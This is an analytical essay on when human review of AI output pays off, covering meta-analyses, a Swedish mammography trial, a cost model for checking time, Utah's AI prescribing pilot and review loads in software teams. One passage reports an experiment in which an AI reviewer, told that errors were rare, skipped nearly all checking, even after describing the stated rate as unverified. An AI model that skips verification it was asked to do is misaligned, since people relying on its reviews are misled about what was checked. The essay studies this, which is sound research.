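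Review can improve AI output even when the synergy score is negative, because the combination can do worse than the person alone and still beat the AI. In the 2024 analysis, the combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54), but better than either alone when the person was stronger (g = 0.46). In more than 95% of the systems in that analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is close to review.

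Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with one research team's experiments, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and AI systems of equal accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

By the accuracy formula, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors on the birds and changed at least 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones on the hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

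Most of these experiments asked people to choose from a fixed set of options. On tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the 2024 analysis found a g of 0.19 for synergy. This was significantly higher than the −0.27 for decisions, though not clearly above zero. Editing a draft report may therefore go better than approving or rejecting a diagnosis.

The 2026 averages have several limits:

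- **Variation:** About 93% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies and not chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.
- **Few tests of AI alone:** Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, could be used to measure synergy. Without eight outlying experiments, the loss shrinks from −0.35 to −0.20.
- **Extraction by AI agents:** AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the authors checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. An auditing agent, which used a model from another company, found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in a sample of 30 papers. It disagreed with 17% of the decisions on which papers to include after full-text review, in cases where it could not get the full text itself.

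Studies of doctors agree with the general pattern but are scarce. In a randomised trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, physicians without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians could consult the model as they liked, so the trial did not quite test review, and some of the gap may come from questions they never asked it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten peer-reviewed studies that met their criteria. In those that also tested the model alone, adding a clinician did not always improve on its performance.

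The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI divided the work. This is only a correlation, since those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways. But a large trial in Sweden shows how well such a division can work.

### Mammography screening in Sweden

The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two forms of breast cancer screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, one radiologist then read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Only 7% of mammograms scored 10, so the AI system mainly served to select which mammograms a second radiologist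 would read.

The radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system could also mark suspicious areas on the image, but the radiologists first looked at the image without the marks, which should have reduced anchoring on the AI's findings. They made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for more tests.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group, 29% more than the 262 in the control group. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765, and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

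Finding more cancers at screening could mean finding more harmless ones, so the trial's main measure was the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women received treatment for cancers that would never have harmed them.

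Hernström and colleagues explain that the risk scores were meant to influence the radiologists. A radiologist who knows that a mammogram is high-risk should miss fewer cancers, and one who knows that it is low-risk should raise fewer false alarms.

This is strong evidence that AI can help radiologists, but it doesn't show that radiologists improve on the AI. The trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, and had no group in which the AI decided alone. Gommers says in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) that the study does not support replacing professionals, because at least one radiologist still read every scan.

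The trial offers one clue about what the radiologists added. The AI system labelled 655 mammograms as extra-high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled 38.9% of them and did not recall the other 400 or so. Doctors diagnosed only 82 cancers between screenings in the whole AI group, so at least 318 of those 400 women had no such diagnosis. Recalling everyone with that label would therefore have caused hundreds of extra false alarms. But a hospital that used the AI system alone could set a stricter threshold for recall, so this doesn't settle whether the radiologists did better than the AI alone would at its best threshold.

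Another Swedish study did test AI alone. According to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, researchers led by Karin Dembrower found in 2023 that AI alone and AI with one radiologist both performed about as well as two radiologists.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Review can be worthwhile even if it lowers average accuracy, because accuracy counts every error equally and some errors are much worse than others. The reviewer who corrects 25 errors in 1,000 outputs and spoils 28.5 correct ones makes the output slightly less accurate. But if a typical error costs $100 and one of the errors she corrects would have cost $10,000, she prevents $12,400 of damage and causes $2,850, so review is worthwhile before counting the cost of her time.

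Vaccaro and colleagues accept this argument for fields such as radiology and bail decisions, provided that people do reduce the number of rare, severe errors. That condition is hard to meet. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a dangerous command. Reviewers can also introduce severe errors themselves. An organisation that keeps review to catch severe errors should therefore measure how many its reviewers catch.

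Accountability is another reason to keep a person involved. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that a person remains accountable for the output, so even if an AI system does the checking, a person must check that system's work. This shows that someone has to answer for the system, but not that they have to read every output. A hospital could instead make a senior radiologist responsible for the system's monthly error rate.

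The strongest reason for caution is that experiments can't count errors that only people can see. Researchers usually give the person and the AI the same information and score both against an answer key. A doctor might adjust a risk estimate because her patient refuses blood transfusions. If the answer key is based on transfusions being available, her correction counts as turning a right answer into a wrong one. In real work, the AI may therefore be less accurate than it is in tests, and the reviewer may be more useful. In the Swedish trial, for example, about 15% of recalls in the AI group were due to symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump, but the AI system scored only the images.

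The averages are therefore a good argument against having people recheck everything when the AI is better at the task and the reviewers have no information that it lacks. They are a much weaker argument against review by someone who has extra information or who checks only the doubtful cases.

An organisation can measure whether review improves its AI's output. *READY or Not* (2026) recommends measuring how often review succeeds, or at least stating the assumed rate openly, before relying on an AI agent. To measure the effect on accuracy, the organisation needs to establish the right answer only for the outputs the reviewer changed, because the others are the same with or without review. It can then count how many outputs she corrected and how many she made wrong.

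The smaller the effect of review on accuracy, the more outputs it takes to detect. With the system that is right 80% of the time, the reviewer's gain of 7.6 points would be distinguishable from chance after about 80 outputs. Detecting her loss of 0.35 points with the system that is right 95% of the time would take roughly 17,000. When the effect is that small, the severity of the errors she corrects and introduces probably matters more than their number.

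## How much checking is worth its cost?

Review can take up much of the time that AI saves. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how much review limits the speedup on GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. An expert takes 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. Someone who reviews every draft can therefore work at most 3.7 times as fast as someone without AI, even if the drafts are perfect and arrive instantly. Checking faster or less often would raise this limit, but improving the AI would not. The 109 minutes is how long GDPval's graders took, so everyday review might be quicker.

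Less checking also lets more errors through. Lijo's paper has a simple model of this trade-off, which gives the amount of checking that costs least overall.

### The best checking time

Suppose an AI system's draft is wrong with probability q, and a worker checks it for V minutes. If there is an error, she finds it in that time with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error. With κ = 5 minutes, she finds 63% of errors in five minutes and 86% in ten. The formula comes from the mathematician Koopman's work on search for the US Navy.

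Repairing an error she finds costs R minutes. An escaped error costs c minutes, which is more than R, and often falls on someone else. The average cost per draft, in minutes, is then:

V + qR + q(c − R)e^(−V/κ)

The three terms are the time spent checking, the cost of repairing every error, and the extra cost of the errors that escape.

One more minute of checking adds a minute to the first term and takes about (q(c − R)/κ)e^(−V/κ) minutes off the last. This saving is largest at the start, when V is zero and the saving is q(c − R)/κ. If that is less than one minute, even the first minute of checking costs more than it saves. So checking pays only if:

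q > κ/(c − R)

Call this threshold t. If q is above t, the worker should keep checking until another minute would save exactly one minute. This happens when e^(−V/κ) = t/q, so the best checking time is:

V = κ ln(q/t)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The share of all drafts with an escaped error is q × e^(−V/κ) = q × t/q = t, so the AI's error rate, q, cancels out. If a worker checks for the best amount of time, this share is therefore the same whether the AI is wrong 20% of the time or 2%.

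In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes (ten hours). The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the worker should check each draft for about 12 minutes. The average time lost per draft is then about 18 minutes, compared with 60 if she doesn't check.

| AI error rate | Best checking time | Detection rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts |
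|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5 |

The detection rate falls as the AI improves, even though this worker is never tired or careless. Reviewers may therefore miss some rare errors because they are using their time sensibly. A low detection rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer is doing a bad job.

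Above the threshold, a more accurate AI saves time but doesn't reduce escaped errors. Halving the error rate from 10% to 5% saves about 3.5 minutes per draft. With an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, making errors twice as easy to find, so that κ falls to 2.5, cuts the best checking time from 12.3 minutes to 7.9 and halves the number of escaped errors. An organisation with a fixed budget might therefore do better to spend it on sources, tests and clear displays of changes than on a more accurate AI.

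The hardest number to find is c, since few organisations know what an escaped error costs them. Lijo suggests working backwards to the cost at which using the AI stops being worthwhile. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants without AI spent 37.7 minutes on a business problem and 84.5% got it right. Consultants with GPT-4 and some advice on how to use it spent 26.2 minutes, but only 60% got it right. The AI saved 11.5 minutes per task and caused 24.5 extra wrong answers per 100 tasks, so it was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct. A manager who can't estimate c exactly can probably still say whether it is more than 47 minutes.

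### Trusting the AI too much

The best checking time depends on how often the AI is wrong (q), which a worker may misjudge. Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time but she believes it is wrong only 1% of the time. She then checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and 85 errors escape per 1,000 drafts instead of 8.5. She saves about 12 minutes per draft, including time on repairs she no longer makes, but the extra escaped errors add about 46 minutes, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft.

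More generally, if a worker believes the AI is m times as reliable as it really is, she loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft, as long as she still checks a little. Anyone who records only how long the work takes will see a gain, because the loss appears later and perhaps in another department.

Overestimating an AI's error rate does less harm than underestimating it. A worker who thinks the rate is ten times higher than it is wastes about 7 minutes per draft on unnecessary checking. Lijo concludes that people should err on the side of suspicion.

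This conclusion is less certain than it looks because the model leaves out false alarms. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time and a suspicious reviewer spoils an extra 3% of the correct drafts, losing 600 minutes on each, she loses another 16 minutes per draft on average. Too much trust is still worse in this example, but counting false alarms cuts the gap by more than half.

### What depends on the exponential formula

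The exponential formula implies that however long the worker has looked, an error she hasn't found yet is as likely to turn up in the next minute as it was in the first. When Lijo tried two other detection curves, the best checking time no longer grew with the logarithm of q, and the share of errors that escaped changed with the AI's error rate. The rule that too much trust saves time but lets more errors through holds more generally, since Lijo proves a version of it for any detection curve.

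The model also assumes that the worker checks for a fixed time. If she instead stops as soon as she finds an error, slightly more errors get through with a better AI. Escaped errors make up 0.84% of drafts when the AI is wrong 2% of the time, compared with 0.60% when it is wrong 30% of the time.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes she would find every error eventually. Some of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment ran checks that could never have exposed the defect. If the worker cannot detect a fifth of all errors and chooses the best checking time for the rest, the share of drafts with an escaped error is t + q/5. That is about 2.8% when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and 1.8% when it is wrong 5% of the time, so a better AI does reduce escaped errors. Most real review is probably closer to this case, so the constant rate of escaped errors is the least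 reliable of the model's results.

Lijo tested parts of the model in an experiment with AI systems as reviewers instead of people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures taken from company filings. It could look up one line of a filing at a time, and was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost. Checking all nine figures took 27 minutes and caught every error, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong (27 minutes divided by 600).

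The reviewer checked more when told that the error rate was higher, as the model predicts, but the change was abrupt. In 96% of reviews it checked either nothing or everything, and it switched near the 4.5% mark. When 30% of drafts were wrong and the reviewer knew this, it missed no errors. When it was told that only 3% were wrong, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Telling it to treat the 3% rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 such reviews, it described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

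This result matters to anyone who uses one AI to check another, because a single wrong number in the instructions stopped most of the checking. We can learn little from it about human reviewers, whose instructions don't usually state the costs.

### When the reviewer doesn't bear the cost

Lijo's worker counts all the time lost to an escaped error, even if someone else loses it. A real reviewer may count only her own share. If that share is 60 of the 600 minutes, her personal threshold is 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. She then wouldn't check an AI that is wrong 9% of the time, even if she knew its error rate and wasn't tired. The organisation would lose an average of 54 minutes per draft, compared with about 18 if she checked for as long as was best for the organisation.

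*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies this conflict in a model where the worker can also do the task herself. She chooses what share of her tasks to give to the AI and how much effort to put into checking its work, and she redoes any task where she finds an error. She gains from a success, loses from a failure and dislikes effort. Her employer also wants successes, but has more at stake and cares less about her effort.

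For a given level of checking, a person's expected payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the share of tasks she delegates to the AI. If delegating one task is worth it, so is delegating all of them. Her best choice is therefore to do everything by hand or to delegate everything, and a small change in her ability or the AI's can change which is better.

In the paper's example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI gets 65%. She gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure, a difference of 14. Delegating without checking makes failure 10 percentage points more likely, so it leaves her 1.4 units worse off on average, before counting the effort she saves. Suppose she is also so poor at finding the AI's errors that checking isn't worth the effort. A small difference in how much effort a task takes can then change how she handles all of them. She does every task herself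 if each takes 1.3 units of effort, but gives them all to the AI and checks none if each takes 1.5.

Workers who already delegate reduce their checking more gradually, but they can still stop entirely. Someone who is worse at finding errors gets less from each unit of effort, and below a certain level of skill even a little checking isn't worth the effort. With the paper's example values, a 30% fall in this skill can cut a worker's checking effort from more than a third of the maximum to zero.

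The employer may lose far more than the worker gains. A worker who delegates a task that would have taken her 1.5 units of effort ends up 0.1 units better off. Her employer is 26 units worse off when a task fails than when it succeeds, so a 10-percentage-point rise in the failure rate means an average loss of 2.6 units per task. The employer values her saved effort at only 0.45 units, so the net loss is 2.15 units per task.

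A better AI can make this worse. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%. The worker now loses only 0.7 units by delegating a task without checking, so if she used to do each task by hand with 1 unit of effort, she will now delegate it. Her employer gains 0.3 units from the saved effort but loses 1.3 from the extra failures, a net loss of 1 unit per task.

If a worker delegates a task to an AI and doesn't check the output, her employer is worse off than if she had done the task by hand only if the AI is less accurate than she is. That is true of fewer and fewer tasks. Once the AI is as accurate as the worker, both she and her employer gain when she delegates. The employer would still want her to check more than she chooses to, because it has more to lose from each error than she does.

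Huang and colleagues fit the model to chest X-ray data to illustrate it, not to test it. Without AI, one clinician got all 14 findings right in 17 of 38 cases. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time and got 15 cases right, while the AI alone got 14 cases right. The drop from 17 to 15 could easily be chance, but the data show how little a person's review can add to an AI's output.

An employer could pay workers to check. In the model, rewarding checking effort leads more workers to check and shrinks the range of abilities at which AI harms the employer. But the employer has to be able to observe the effort. If it pays for the minutes a draft is open, workers may leave drafts open without reading them. It could instead reward workers for catching planted errors.

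### How many clean outputs are enough?

A worker should stop checking if the AI's error rate is below the threshold, but someone has to find out what that rate is. The usual way is to audit a sample of outputs. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p on each output. The chance that k outputs are all correct is (1 − p)^k. If this chance is 5% or less and the audit still finds no errors, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p. Solving for k gives:

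k ≥ ln 20 / (−ln(1 − p)) ≈ 3/p

An audit must check 59 outputs and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. The number rises to 299 for a threshold of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. In Lijo's example, where the threshold is about 0.85%, it is 352. If the audit finds one error, the number of outputs needed rises from about 3/p to about 4.7/p, where p is the threshold. In Lijo's example, that is roughly 560 outputs.

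The rule holds only if the sample is random and comes from the same kind of work as the output being judged. The AI must also stay the same, so a new version needs a new audit.

The rule's most important assumption is that auditors find every error. If they catch only half, they must find no errors in about twice as many outputs to support the same conclusion. Programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment caught 39% of silent defects. Auditors who did no better would have to find no errors in about 900 outputs to establish that the error rate is below 0.85%. An organisation therefore can't safely rely on ordinary, hurried review to show that review is unnecessary.

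Lijo's experiment illustrates the rule with a nearly perfect auditor, a program that compared every figure with the filings. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 140 briefs without an error. This puts its error rate below 2.1%, although the briefs were not fully independent because they covered only 20 sets of filings. With a threshold of 4.5%, about 67 error-free briefs would have been enough. The AI reviewer, which was not given this record, checked every line of 20 drafts and corrected nothing. Drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much as having the larger model write the briefs alone.

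### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot in Utah reduces review in stages. Since October 5, 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has prescribed acne treatments to adults, based on a questionnaire and photos of their faces. It handles mild to moderate acne, and according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, it passes anything other than creams and similar treatments to the company's clinicians. The company's agreement with the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs for 12 months and doesn't let the company disclaim liability for harm from the AI's output (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

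ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages:

| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician |

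Only the first stage is human-in-the-loop review, because from the second stage on, the patient receives the prescription before a physician sees it. To move to the next stage, the company must get written approval from the state and meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

By the 3/p rule, 100 cases with no errors would show that the error rate is below about 3%. But the target of 95% agreement allows physicians to disagree with five of the 100 prescriptions, and the true rate of disagreement could then be as high as about 10%. With 25 disagreements in 500 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. If physicians agreed with all 500, the rate would be below 0.6%.

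Two good dermatologists might choose different creams, so counting every disagreement as an error could make the AI look worse than it is. On the other hand, the physicians see the AI's prescription before they decide, so anchoring may lead them to agree with prescriptions they would not have written themselves. The company could get better evidence by having physicians prescribe for some patients without seeing the AI's choice, then comparing the two prescriptions.

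The absence of serious adverse events in the first stage proves even less. Two physicians approve every prescription in that stage, so the result can't show what would happen without them. The numbers are also small. If one patient in 50 had a serious reaction, there would still be a 13% chance of seeing none among 100 patients.

Whether the first stage is long enough depends on how much harm a wrong prescription does. Suppose a physician needs two minutes on average to find an error and five to correct it, while a badly chosen cream takes an hour to put right. The threshold is then 2/(60 − 5), or 3.6%, and 100 cases without an error would be just enough to justify less checking. For a drug that could put someone in hospital, 100 would be far too few. The company was sensible to start with acne, but success there would not justify a similar schedule for riskier drugs.

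The company also tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch, its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL. If auditors had found no errors in 10,000 representative cases, the error rate would be below about 0.03%, and the first 100 patients would add little. But KSL gives no error rate for those tests, and cases the company selected may be easier than those of the patients who sign up.

The third stage has a different weakness, because an audit's ability to detect errors depends on the number of cases reviewed rather than the percentage. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month, a 10% sample contains 100. If it writes 100, the sample contains only ten, and with an error rate of 2%, there is about an 82% chance that none of the ten contains an error. A fixed minimum number of reviews would solve this.

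In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the state's earlier pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), pointed out that the system must pass cases with conflicting information to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician's review at any time. Sending doubtful cases to a physician is a good use of her time, but it can't replace reviewing a random sample of cases. If the system makes an error without detecting a problem, it won't refer the case, and the patient may have no reason to ask for a review.

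## Can review be kept up as output grows and reviewers lose practice?

Even if ten minutes of checking is worthwhile for each output, an organisation may not have enough reviewers to spend ten minutes on every one. *Flow-by-Flow* expresses this limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the total time the reviewers have. When V × L exceeds C, reviewers have to skip some outputs or spend less time on each.

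The paper proves that a load growing by a fixed percentage each year eventually overtakes a capacity growing by a fixed amount, however much spare capacity there was at first. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed team of reviewers delays this by only ln 2/ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Cutting the growth rate to 15% nearly doubles the time left. But growth may slow by itself, and if better tools let reviewers work faster every year, capacity could also grow by a percentage and keep up.

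Output has grown quickly in some fields that accept work from anyone. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an analysis of more than two million preprints, in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on field and background. In December 2025, Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Patent review gets worse when examiners have less time. Examiners who get fewer hours per application after a promotion search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

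Escaped errors can therefore grow faster than output. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 code changes for ten minutes each, 100 of them are wrong, and she needs five minutes on average to find an error. By Lijo's formula, about 14 errors escape. If she then gets 2,000 changes and can spend only five minutes on each, about 74 of the 200 errors escape, more than five times as many. To bring the number back to 14, the AI's error rate would have to fall from 10% to below 2%.

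### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. Output was measured as merged pull requests (proposed code changes accepted into the company's code) per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

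The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Researchers estimate that AI raised output by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1. They can't be more precise because part of the rise occurred among all developers at once, whether or not they used AI.

The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives rough totals:

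| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Reviewed by a person | 890 | 2,110 |
| Commented on by a human reviewer | 390 | 650 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 110 | 990 |

Human reviewers therefore did more work in total, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. A reviewer whose load has doubled probably reads less carefully, although a silent approval may also follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

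The company dealt with its backlog by sending a smaller share of changes through review with written human comments, not by reviewing faster. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of all merged pull requests took more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge, and this shift brought the figure down in early 2026. For pull requests that received a written human comment, the figure was about 63 hours before the surge, peaked near 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. Late in the study, the company also began to let some changes through with AI review and automatic approval.

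Some academic reviewers have also handed their work to AI. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

### Why reverts did not rise

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because it broke something, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. They should have become more common if less human review had let many more serious defects through. He and colleagues also found that developers opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging an AI-written change more often than after merging other changes. But the developers also opened more new features, so they seem to have been busier in general.

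These results may mean the company could do without some of its human review. The share of changes with no human reviewer rose from about a ninth to almost a third, and nothing obvious went wrong. Many of the missing reviews might have been silent approvals that would have caught little.

But the company also added AI review to most changes, and the coding models improved during the study. Reviewers could have become less effective while the code they received got better, which would leave the revert rate flat. The result is weak evidence of what would happen if a company dropped human review without adding AI review. If the company exempted its safest changes first, the result is also weak evidence of what would happen if it exempted the rest.

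The other possibility is that the damage is real but slow to appear. Developers revert a change when they notice a problem and can trace it to that change. They rarely revert code for being repetitive or hard to understand, even though such code slows later work. A flaw also becomes harder to revert once other code depends on it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss outages, poor maintainability and defects that nobody has fixed yet.

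Other research is mixed. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that open-source projects became more complex in the long term after adopting the AI coding tool Cursor. A controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues found no penalty when developers extended code that others had written with AI.

At the company's AI usage levels of April 2026, the model implies that AI increased a developer's bug-fix pull requests 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The larger increase in bug fixes is hard to interpret because developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones, and the researchers had no access to the company's bug tracker.

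The evidence rules out a sudden collapse in quality. Beyond that, both explanations could be partly true. A quick human approval might not help catch obvious breakage, while a careful review might still improve the design. The company could find out more by having people carefully review a random sample of the changes that now skip human review. It could also measure whether developers take longer to modify code that no person reviewed.

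### How reviewers ration their attention

Reviewers also decide for themselves which changes are worth their time. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 AI-written pull requests. About 78% said they have had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

The survey asked how willing people were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automatic checks. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely":

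| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Restructuring that should not alter behaviour | 52% | 20% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The largest gap is for restructuring, where the author claims the program's behavior hasn't changed. Automatic checks can miss a subtle difference, so the reviewer has to rely partly on the author's understanding of the code. Reviewers want an explanation for security-sensitive code whoever wrote it. The gaps probably overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI-written changes always came second and asked specifically about additional human explanation.

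Before starting a detailed review of an AI-written change, 67% of respondents wanted it to pass its tests, 57% wanted a clear description of its purpose, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The most common reason for postponing or skipping a review was a vague or generic AI-written description, which 65% selected. About half selected very large changes that the author had not split up, and about half selected behaviour changes without tests. Only 19% said they applied the same entry criteria to everyone.

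These rules move work back to the person who submitted the change. That seems fair, since AI has reduced the work of writing code more than the work of reviewing it. But a language model can write a clear description and tests, so these are becoming weaker signs that a person has understood the change. Rahman and colleagues suggest that reviewers may therefore give more weight to signs of human involvement, such as quick answers to questions. One respondent now asks "who will own the change after merge".

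Reviewers under pressure may not do what they say they do. At the company that doubled its output, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. That is much less extra scrutiny than the survey answers might suggest.

### Output that a program can check

In mathematics, a program can take over much of the checking. Suppose an AI company posted 700 mathematics papers in one day. If a specialist needed two working days per paper, which is quick for research mathematics, reading them all would take 1,400 working days, or about six years for one person. In practice, the work would have to be divided among specialists in many fields, who have their own research to do.

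Much of this work would be unnecessary if the proofs were also written as code that a computer can check. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones. If it accepts a proof, the theorem as written in Lean is true, and no one needs to check the steps for mistakes such as a wrong sign.

Someone still has to confirm that the theorem as written in Lean is the one mathematicians wanted to prove. If a problem concerns all networks of a certain kind, but the Lean definition accidentally leaves out the difficult ones, the checker could accept a correct proof of a much easier theorem. Reading a statement and its definitions usually takes far less time than reading a proof, so proof code still greatly reduces the work of review. It can't show whether a result is important, or help readers understand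 why it is true.

If only half of the 700 papers came with such code, people would still have to check the other 350 in the ordinary way or first translate their proofs into Lean. *Flow-by-Flow* excludes fields with mechanical checks from its argument that output will overwhelm reviewers. But a field may be only partly within that exception, depending on how much of its output is in a form a program can check.

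### Do experts lose skill when they use AI?

Reviewers need skill as well as time, and Bainbridge argued that people lose skills they no longer practise. The most direct evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark suspicious growths on the video. One measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

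*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). This drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to use AI, and the two periods may have differed in season or patients.

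A newer trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often they found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more:

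| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after having AI than before. But the trial could have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly 5 percentage points to a rise of 2. The less experienced doctors were also gaining ordinary experience over about two years, which could have hidden some loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

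The studies also measured skill at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations during the months when researchers tested them without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. AI also did not improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it much. An organisation that uses AI every day is closer to the Polish study, because its reviewers won't have months without AI in which to recover any lost skill.

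Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year observational study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unassisted detection rates did not fall after a hospital introduced AI. Again, three years of extra practice could have offset a loss. The colonoscopy evidence makes it plausible that doctors can lose skill within months, but one study that found a loss and two that did not, all with different designs, are too few to establish how common or how large the loss is.

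### Do beginners still learn?

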